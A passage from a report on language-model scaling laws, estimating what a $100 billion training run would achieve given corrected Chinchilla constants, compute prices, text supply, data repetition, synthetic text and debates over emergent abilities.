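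The original paper had contained warning signs. It gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the other two methods supported that ratio. The corrected formula also gives about 20. Before the correction, other researchers had already used the faulty numbers. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* gives examples that include studies of running costs and carbon emissions and the design of a small open-source model.

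| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |
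| No limit | infinite | infinite | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original and corrected formulas give similar results for GPT-3 but different predictions for further scaling. With one hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original formula predicts that loss would fall by 0.12, and the corrected one predicts 0.09. The original formula puts the loss of that run at 1.814, slightly below the corrected formula's irreducible loss of 1.817, which no amount of compute could beat. The corrected figure has a standard error of 0.03, so the conflict is less sharp than the decimals suggest. Still, the original formula puts Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss at 0.25, over 50% more than the corrected formula's 0.16.

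The formulas also give a rough estimate of how much compute the 2020 advice wasted. A model with a better ratio could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40% of its compute under the original constants, or about 60% under the corrected ones. That is a large waste, but correcting it lowers loss by less than a single tenfold increase in compute does.

### Diminishing returns are part of the law

When a developer splits each budget in the best way, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

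L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* puts the exponent γ at 0.155 for the original fit and 0.178 for Epoch AI's. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes 30 to 34% of the reducible loss, regardless of the starting amount of compute. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post that rewrites the original formula in terms of compute alone, gives exponents of 0.151 and 0.156 for the two terms.

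Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that scaling can still remove, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before. With the original constants, the first tenfold step from Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.072, the next by 0.051 and the one after that by 0.036. If the price of compute stays the same, each step costs ten times as much as the last, so the price of lowering the loss by a given amount rises about fourteenfold per step.

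These exponents are much larger than the 0.05 of 2020, but they apply only to the part of the loss above the floor (the reducible loss), whereas Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss. For small models with high losses, the two rules give similar predictions. At Chinchilla's level, only an eighth of the loss is reducible, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the total by less than 4%, compared with 11% under the 2020 rule. On logarithmic axes, the curve of total loss bends as it nears the floor, while the reducible loss continues in a straight line. The formula predicts this bend, though it could be mistaken for a breakdown of the law if only the total loss is plotted.

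A scaling law would fail if a larger model, trained with the same recipe and enough data, had a clearly higher loss than the formula predicted, but a small improvement is not a failure. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) describes the laws as useful because they make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. Lu also argues that compute in these formulas is an abstract quantity, so the practical burden of scaling depends on how efficiently developers can supply compute as well as on the exponent. Cheaper chips can make the next increase in compute affordable without changing the curve.

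### Where the power laws might come from

Nobody has derived the fitted constants from first principles, but there are plausible reasons to expect a power law. One is that patterns in text range from very common, such as basic grammar, to rare, such as the plot of an obscure novel. Suppose that the frequency of the kth most common pattern is proportional to 1/k^1.3, and that a model learns the most common patterns first. After it has learned K patterns, the combined frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/K^0.3, so each tenfold increase in K roughly halves the remaining error.

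*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) credits a 2021 study by Hutter with working out this kind of relation for a model that simply memorizes. The blog post *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) applies the idea to deep learning in general, arguing that natural datasets are full of increasingly rare features and that a well-designed network mostly reveals a power law already in the data.

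Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers another explanation, based on the network. A language model has to represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Liu finds that the loss from this interference is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width of the vectors. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters, N, grows as m³, so this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3), close to the fitted exponent of 0.34. With a similar argument about training time, Liu predicts that loss falls with compute as C^(−1/6), an exponent of 0.167, which lies between the two fits of the Chinchilla data.

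The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because similar curves can have different causes, as *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* also notes. The cause matters to someone planning a very large run. A new architecture may do little to change the slope if it comes from the data, but might steepen it if it comes from how transformers store features. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs improved more slowly with compute than transformers did on the same task, which counts against a purely data-based explanation. A supporter of that explanation could reply that the LSTM was too poorly suited to the task to reveal the structure in the data.

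### How far researchers have checked the curve

Researchers usually fit scaling data with a power law. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li et al.) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 used one, although most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. This is good evidence that power laws describe many experiments well, but weaker evidence that they hold far beyond those experiments, because researchers often choose the form before they fit it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different ranges can have different slopes.

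Chinchilla tested an extrapolation, since its compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, and it beat Gopher as predicted. But that result mainly confirmed the advice about how to divide compute between model size and training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only those two comparable models at large scale. A run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would use about 20,000 times the largest fixed budget. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are evidence about runs of that size or larger.

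How well a formula extrapolates depends partly on which small runs it is fitted to, and a formula can fit those runs almost perfectly but still extrapolate badly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival in which parameters and data interact rather than contributing separate terms. When both were fitted to one full set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and the rival did only slightly better far outside the range. With a sparser selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the range was four times as large as with the full set, and about six times the rival's.

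Chance also makes single runs hard to interpret. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that starting the same training from different random parameters can change the loss by up to 4%. At Chinchilla's loss, that would be about 0.08, slightly more than the drop the formula predicts from ten times the compute. If frontier runs varied nearly that much, one disappointing run would be weak evidence against the scaling law.

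Developers can learn more from each training run by tracking its loss throughout. *Universal scaling law* (Xiao et al., 2026) extends the usual formulas from the final loss to the loss at any point in training, and tests them across several architectures, optimizers and types of data. If these predictions are reliable, a developer could notice trouble in an expensive run long before it ends.

The power law might stop holding at higher compute, for example if the supply of rare patterns runs out. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* cites a 2022 model by Maloney and colleagues in which the power law ends because the data contain only a limited range of features. Hoffmann and colleagues also found some curvature in their results, which their formula doesn't include. When they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest budgets, the slopes differed, and they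 suspected that even smaller models might be best at very high compute.

Fresh data might run out too. Weng treats training on limited data separately from training on unlimited data, and the Chinchilla formula applies only to the unlimited case. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out that the formula does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones and cannot represent overfitting, so a run that reuses its text many times needs a different law. A bend in the loss curve caused by a data shortage would limit pure scaling, even if the original law still held for fresh text.

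### A test score with a ceiling

To predict ability, people sometimes extrapolate test scores instead of loss. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), Hemant Shukla did this with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shukla concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that scale alone was no longer the path to human-level AI.

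He drew an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵, and had it level off near 95%. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

A test score can't rise above 100%, so any model that keeps improving will eventually gain fewer points per step. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halved a model's errors. A score of 80% would rise to 90%, then to 95% and 97.5%. The gains would shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5, although the model had improved by the same proportion each time. This flattening comes from the test's upper limit and would appear even if the model were also learning to do things the test doesn't cover.

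Two models are too few to locate the ceiling of Shukla's S-shaped curve, because fitting one means estimating at least a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness. He tried several other kinds of curve and took their agreement at high compute as support, but the ones he names all level off by definition. The models also differed in training data, design and post-training, so the curve does not isolate the effect of compute.

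Shukla also mistakenly applied an exponent of 0.34 to compute, when Hoffmann and colleagues give it as the exponent for parameters. With 0.34, a tenfold increase in compute would remove 54% of the reducible loss. The correct exponents, 0.155 to 0.178, give 30 to 34% and fall outside his uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. The error makes the loss approach its floor too quickly, which would tend to make the scores level off too early.

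This curve is not evidence that scale alone will not be enough, though Shukla may still be right about that. Two months later, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that more compute in initial training was still making models more capable, although a growing share of the progress came from post-training.

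## What $100 billion would buy in compute and data

The scaling formulas predict loss from compute, so the $100 billion must first be converted into a number of operations. That number depends on whether the developer rents chips by the hour or buys them, and on how long the training run lasts.

### Renting chips for a single run

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is still a common unit for comparing prices. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A large run gets perhaps 40% of that speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At $2 an hour, $100 billion buys 50 billion chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ seconds:

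1.8 × 10¹⁴ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Two dollars an hour is a low price for an H100 in late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average of $2.82. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transaction price and a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. IntuitionLabs' September guide to chip prices lists H100s from $1.99 at specialist providers and from $6.88 to $14.24 on demand at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At $2.74, the same money buys about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

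Newer chips roughly make up the difference. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, and SemiAnalysis lists it at $3.68 an hour, so $100 billion of B200 time comes to nearly 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But nobody has placed an order this large. The buyer might get a volume discount, or might push up the price in a market where SemiAnalysis already showed some H100 rentals as sold out in early 2026, so the figure of 7 × 10²⁸ could easily be off by a factor of two.

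Enough chips would also have to be available. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. Fitting 50 billion H100-hours into nine months takes 7.6 million H100s. Each draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, for a total of 10 gigawatts. B200s doing the same work would need about 6 gigawatts.

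OpenAI's total computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which estimates 1.9 for the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year, OpenAI would pass 6 gigawatts around the start of 2027, but that capacity would be spread across many sites and partly used to serve customers. A forum discussion, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, predicts training systems of 5 gigawatts between 2028 and 2030. On that forecast, a developer could not do the rented run now but could within a few years.

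### Buying the hardware

A developer could also spend the $100 billion on machines and train on them for 100 days. IntuitionLabs cites $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight B200s. At $450,000 per server, the budget would buy about 1.8 million chips, and running them for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed would give 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If a third of the budget went on buildings, power equipment and networks, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate is therefore roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, though it could shift by nearly a factor of two in either direction because prices for a complete rack of 72 newer chips range from $3 million to $6.5 million.

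The rented run gets seven times as much compute because the whole budget goes to one model. A buyer would still own the cluster after the 100-day run and could do about 17 more if the chips lasted five years. Companies that announce $100 billion investments more often mean buying a cluster, so 10²⁸ is the more realistic figure and 7 × 10²⁸ is the one more favorable to scaling.

### How large a step this is

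OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outsiders usually estimate it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how many tenfold increases each way of spending the money would buy from three possible starting points.

| Starting point | Its compute (FLOP) | Steps to 10²⁸ (bought hardware) | Steps to 7 × 10²⁸ (rented run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, outside estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 | 3.5 |
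| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | more than 2.0 | more than 2.8 |
| GPT-4.5, outside estimate | 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 to 1.5 | 2.1 to 2.4 |

Training compute grew by five tenfold steps from 2017 to 2022, and none of these combinations comes close to that. However, the rented run would be a 700-fold increase from 10²⁶ FLOP, not far short of the roughly 1,200-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Five tenfold steps from 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $14 trillion at $2 an hour.

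The Claude figure comes from McCandlish, who said it covered most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the total includes post-training, so the pretraining runs were smaller still.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, the forum's hardware analyst, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and he halved that guess after McCandlish's statement. Outside estimates for other companies' models, including GPT-4, could be wrong by as much.

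McCandlish's figure fits what Anthropic had said before. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This low starting point helps the case for scaling because it leaves more room to scale. If the best models of 2026 had already used 10²⁷ FLOP, the rented run would add fewer than two steps, but many of them used less than a tenth of that. The low starting point also counts against the case, because Anthropic could afford much larger runs and chose not to do them.

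### Why developers train smaller models than they could afford

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, so one such run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's bill. If spending kept growing 4x per year, Anthropic's annualized spending would pass $100 billion in about eight months, so a $100 billion budget is not absurd for one company.

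Much of the money goes on running models for customers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so larger models cost proportionally more to run. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the rented run would produce a model with about 24 trillion parameters. Generating a million tokens with it would cost about $67, assuming $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of full speed, compared with $2.50 for a model trained at the same ratio with 10²⁶ FLOP. Real costs would be higher for both, because generating text rarely keeps chips that busy.

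Memory is another obstacle. At one byte per parameter, the larger model takes up 24 terabytes, the full memory of 300 H100s. Nesov thinks OpenAI, xAI and Meta could serve models with tens of trillions of parameters in 2026 to 2028 only if they got enough of Google's TPU chips or something similar.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and serving T tokens takes 2NT, so serving uses as much compute as training once customers have used three times as many tokens as the model trained on. A developer that expects more use than that has a strong reason to train a smaller model on more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio suggests. "How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead" describes two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, that each trained on about 15 trillion tokens but use only 30 to 37 billion parameters per token, which gives 400 to 500 training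 tokens for each parameter in use.

Developers also need compute for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, if a company moved three-quarters of its research compute into one giant run, its other progress would slow to 54% of the previous rate. The exponents are assumptions, but the trade-off is real because researchers can't tell which ideas work without testing them.

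Those experiments cut costs quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of algorithmic progress that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) rounds to a threefold saving each year. At that rate, matching the results of a $100 billion training run would cost $33 billion a year later and $11 billion the year after that. A company that does the giant run now gets a lead of perhaps two years over a company that spends a tenth as much, and it may have given up much of its research to pay for the run.

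Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of compute. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, so a larger model needs more compute at this stage, just as it does when serving customers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research and says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need huge amounts of it. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run.

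If Kaplan is right, a larger run is a poor way to spend the next dollar, though it might still produce a capability jump. A developer could reasonably turn down a jump that costs $100 billion if research would deliver the same jump for $10 billion two years later.

Larger runs are still coming. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 15 times McCandlish's figure but a fiftieth of the rented run.

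### The loss that the formulas predict

With C = 6ND and D = 20N, compute becomes 120N², and the number of parameters is

N = √(C/120)

For 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, this gives 24 trillion parameters and 480 trillion tokens. The next table shows the results of the Chinchilla formula for these numbers, with both the original constants and those corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues. It assumes for now that no text is repeated.

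| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 28 billion | 2.486 | 2.442 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 1.804 | 1.880 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (bought hardware) | 9 trillion | 180 trillion | 1.748 | 1.845 |
| 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP (rented run) | 24 trillion | 480 trillion | 1.733 | 1.837 |

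Under the original constants, loss falls by 0.55 from GPT-2 to Chinchilla, but by 0.07, about an eighth as much, from 10²⁶ FLOP to the rented run. Perplexity drops from 12.0 to 6.9 over the first interval and from 6.1 to 5.7 over the second. The contrast is sharper under the corrected constants, where loss falls by 0.47 and then by 0.04.

The proportional reductions in loss are similar. The move from GPT-2 to Chinchilla removed 69% of the reducible loss, and the rented run would remove 62% of what remains at 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the corrected constants, the figures are 75% and 69%. Even the bought hardware would remove about half of it in 100 days. If abilities depend on the share of reducible loss removed, $100 billion could be expected to bring something like the progress from GPT-2 to Chinchilla, but it would bring little if they depend on the absolute drop in loss.

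The proportional figure also depends less on the training recipe. These constants describe DeepMind's training methods, text and tokenizer from 2022, and the best recipe of 2026 is much more efficient. If the improvements are equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute, the reducible loss at 10²⁶ FLOP would be about half what the table implies, and the $100 billion would lower the loss by about 0.04 instead of 0.07. It would still remove roughly the same share of the reducible loss, provided the exponents had stayed the same.

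These estimates extrapolate the formula far beyond the data used to fit it. The rented run uses about 120,000 times Chinchilla's compute and more than 20 million times the largest fixed compute budget behind the fit. At that distance, a slight change in the exponents would matter. So would an error in the irreducible loss, because the formula predicts that the rented run's loss would be only 0.02 to 0.04 above it. That gap is about as large as the standard error of the corrected irreducible loss.

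### Whether enough text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough estimate of the supply of text. It puts the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate discounts low-quality text and already includes the benefit of repeated training on good text. The paper projected that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

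The 180 trillion tokens for the bought hardware would fit within the central estimate. The 480 trillion for the rented run would exceed it but are well inside the interval. The rented run would need 32 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1-0528 or Kimi K2 trained on. Even if that much text is on the internet, a developer would still have to collect it from sites that may block automated copying and filter it without discarding too much.

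Training could require even more text. Many recent models, including those two, are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network to process each token. "How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead" suggests that when a model uses one thirty-second of its parameters at a time, the best ratio might be 240 tokens per parameter in use. At 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, that means about 1,700 trillion tokens, which is above the top of the interval. The ratio is a forum writer's guess, but if it is roughly right, developers training the best current designs would run out of text sooner than the Chinchilla ratio implies.

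### Training on the same text repeatedly

A developer short of text can go over it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using about 400 training runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. Up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text. After that, each pass was worth less than the one before. Their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

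D_eff = U × [1 + 15.4(1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

where U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of passes after the first.

Suppose a developer has 30 trillion good tokens, twice what the two Chinese models used. Training on them four times would be equivalent to using 112 trillion fresh tokens, close to the 120 trillion processed. Sixteen passes would supply the 480 trillion tokens the rented run needs, but would be equivalent to only about 320 trillion fresh ones. Endless repetition would be equivalent to at most 490 trillion.

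This reduction barely affects the prediction. Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters when a model is too large for its unique data, which would reduce the effective size of the 24-trillion-parameter model to about 9 trillion. Putting both effective values into the original Chinchilla formula raises the predicted loss by about 0.009, so the run would keep around seven-eighths of its 0.07 improvement. This estimate is rough because it combines two formulas with separately fitted constants, and because 24 trillion parameters is more than 2,000 times the size of the largest model in the repetition experiments.

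The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that repeating a token can stop helping but never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it starts to memorize that text and predicts new text less well. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty that grows with repetition. Under this law, further passes over the data eventually raise the loss, and the developer does better to spend the compute on a larger model. When data were limited, a model trained as the law recommended outperformed the alternatives.

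Other researchers disagree about which way to adjust the model's size. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) interprets Muennighoff and colleagues' results as support for training smaller models over more passes. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a limit on useful model size for a fixed set of unique text and unlimited training. As the model grows, the loss from having too few parameters falls while the loss from overfitting rises. Their sum is lowest at a certain size, and a developer should not enlarge the model beyond it, even with more compute. The derivation fits earlier experiments by Hernandez and colleagues in which larger models eventually did worse on heavily repeated data.

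### Much larger models on a fixed dataset

A group at the company Q Labs came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarize a paper by Baron and colleagues that trained transformers on fixed datasets while varying the amount of data, the model's size and the number of passes. They find that the best number of parameters keeps growing with compute, even when the amount of text does not. Their law is

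L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F(1 − 1/M)^μ / (N^ν U^ε R^ρ)

U is again the number of unique tokens, R is the total number of passes over them, and M is the number of models whose predictions the developer averages. The first three terms come from Chinchilla. The fourth is an overfitting penalty, like the one in Lovelace and colleagues, and disappears when the model sees each token only once. The last is the benefit of averaging several models' predictions (ensembling), which is zero for a single model and levels off as M grows.

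The main practical change is to weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages memorization. Lovelace and colleagues had already found that strong weight decay cuts the overfitting coefficient by about 70%. Vegesna and colleagues say that earlier laws for limited data kept it fixed at all scales, which made large models look worse than they need to be. They fitted rules for increasing weight decay with model size and the number of passes over the data. Under those rules, larger models trained for more passes kept improving where earlier recipes got worse.

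One way to build the ensembles is to train several models from different random starting points, which requires a full run for each. The other uses less compute and saves copies of one model during a single run. In the second half of that run, the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and the copies saved at the low points make different enough errors for averaging to help.

For 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's ratio gives 250 billion parameters. At 10²⁹ FLOP, a little more than the rented run, the Q Labs law gives nearly 7,000 times as many, or more than 1.5 quadrillion, summed across every model in the ensemble. By the 6ND rule, 10²⁹ FLOP would train that many parameters for only about two passes over 5 trillion tokens, but Vegesna and colleagues say the models train for several. The total therefore probably counts saved copies from the same run as separate models, and no single network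 would be nearly that large. Summing the ensemble may also explain part of the conflict with "Practical Scaling Laws", since adding models can raise the total after the best size for one model has stopped growing.

That prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Vegesna and colleagues illustrate how they fitted the weight-decay rule with runs on 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. At 16 times the compute used for fitting, the rules came within 0.01 of the best loss in every direction they tested. That is a good result for such an extrapolation, but it is weak evidence of how the rules would perform at 10²⁹ FLOP. An error of 0.01 would also be about a seventh of the improvement that the original Chinchilla constants predict for the rented run.

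Vegesna and colleagues motivate the approach by comparing models with people. They estimate that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that a person experiences about 200 million tokens of language. Counting each synapse as a parameter gives 500,000 parameters per token, compared with one parameter for every 20 tokens in Chinchilla. They conclude that current networks are far too small. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a synapse may not correspond to a parameter, and people also learn from seeing, moving and talking to others.

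If the law did hold, it would greatly ease the data problem, because 5 trillion tokens is far less than developers already have. But a lot would depend on the repetition and ensembling, because under the original Chinchilla constants, even an infinitely large model that read 5 trillion tokens once would have a loss of 1.80, no better than the 10²⁶ FLOP run. Running the ensemble's 1.5 quadrillion parameters for every token would also cost over $4,000 per million tokens at the earlier prices, so a developer would probably use the ensemble to train a smaller model.

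Whether this still counts as pure scaling is debatable. Any fixed recipe needs tuning such as adjusting weight decay to the size of the model, but averaging many models changes the method, even if each one is an ordinary transformer.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have existing models write new training text, which takes little computation compared with the run itself. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token could write 450 trillion tokens with about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over 1% of the rented run's budget. Even if writing used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as training does, it would take around a tenth of the budget.

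How much models learn from such text is less certain. Rewording documents seems to work better than repeating them. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) compared ten passes over the original text with one pass over ten different rewordings. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was about 24% with repetition and 29% with rewording.

A reworded document contains few facts that were not in the original or in the training data of the model that reworded it, so each additional version should help less. Careless use of generated text can also do harm. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare patterns disappeared first, which are the patterns a much larger model would be expected to learn. The danger is smaller when developers keep the original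 text in the training mixture, and smaller still in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and discard the wrong ones.

Nobody has published a test of synthetic text at hundreds of trillions of tokens. A developer who used it to fill the gap would also change the data mixture, which counts as algorithmic progress in this report. The purest version of the $100 billion run, with 480 trillion fresh tokens from the same sources as today's models, may therefore be impossible at any price.

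## Whether lower loss brings new abilities

By the Chinchilla formulas, the rented $100 billion run would lower the total loss only slightly but remove about two-thirds of the reducible part. The benefit depends on how abilities respond to loss. A model might get steadily better at a task as its loss falls, or it might fail through many rounds of scaling and then begin to succeed after one more small drop. Researchers have reported both patterns.

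### Abilities that appear only in larger models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an arithmetic test that involves adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. Adding four- or five-digit numbers required the full GPT-3, trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

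Some techniques also worked only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting improved LaMDA's answers to mathematics problems only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. However, another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that such thresholds can move and that better data might let models gain an ability with less compute.

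### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L

If each answer has five digits, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets 3% of its answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 33% right, and at 95% it gets 77%. The model has improved steadily at writing digits, but it has gone from getting almost every answer wrong to getting most of them right.

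"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with size when the score counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance, which a short test can easily miss. A model with 30% accuracy per digit gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

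Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. The three researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough rule.

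This is good evidence that many abilities develop gradually, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a sum gets little use from an answer with four correct digits out of five. Smooth progress on each digit can make whole sums reliable, which counts as a capability jump. Developers may be able to predict such a jump if they measure the parts of a task as well as the whole.

### Abilities tied to a level of loss

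Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the critique fully dispelled the notion of emergence, and in October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested. Wei and colleagues had already considered part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models' loss on the correct answers fell while their scores stayed flat. But they also saw scores jump on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

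In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared abilities with loss directly. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all with the same design, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger and trained on less.

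On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Those four were the broad exam MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the school math problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Du and colleagues suspect that these four tests were harder. The format doesn't explain the difference, because scores also rose from the start on a reading test with the same kind of multiple-choice questions as MMLU.

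Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring method caused the threshold. On the two examinations, the probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until loss fell to the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, a model that guesses with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Du and colleagues found that models with loss above the threshold did no better than 0.75. This weakens one of the arguments for the mirage, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used the Brier score to show that some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

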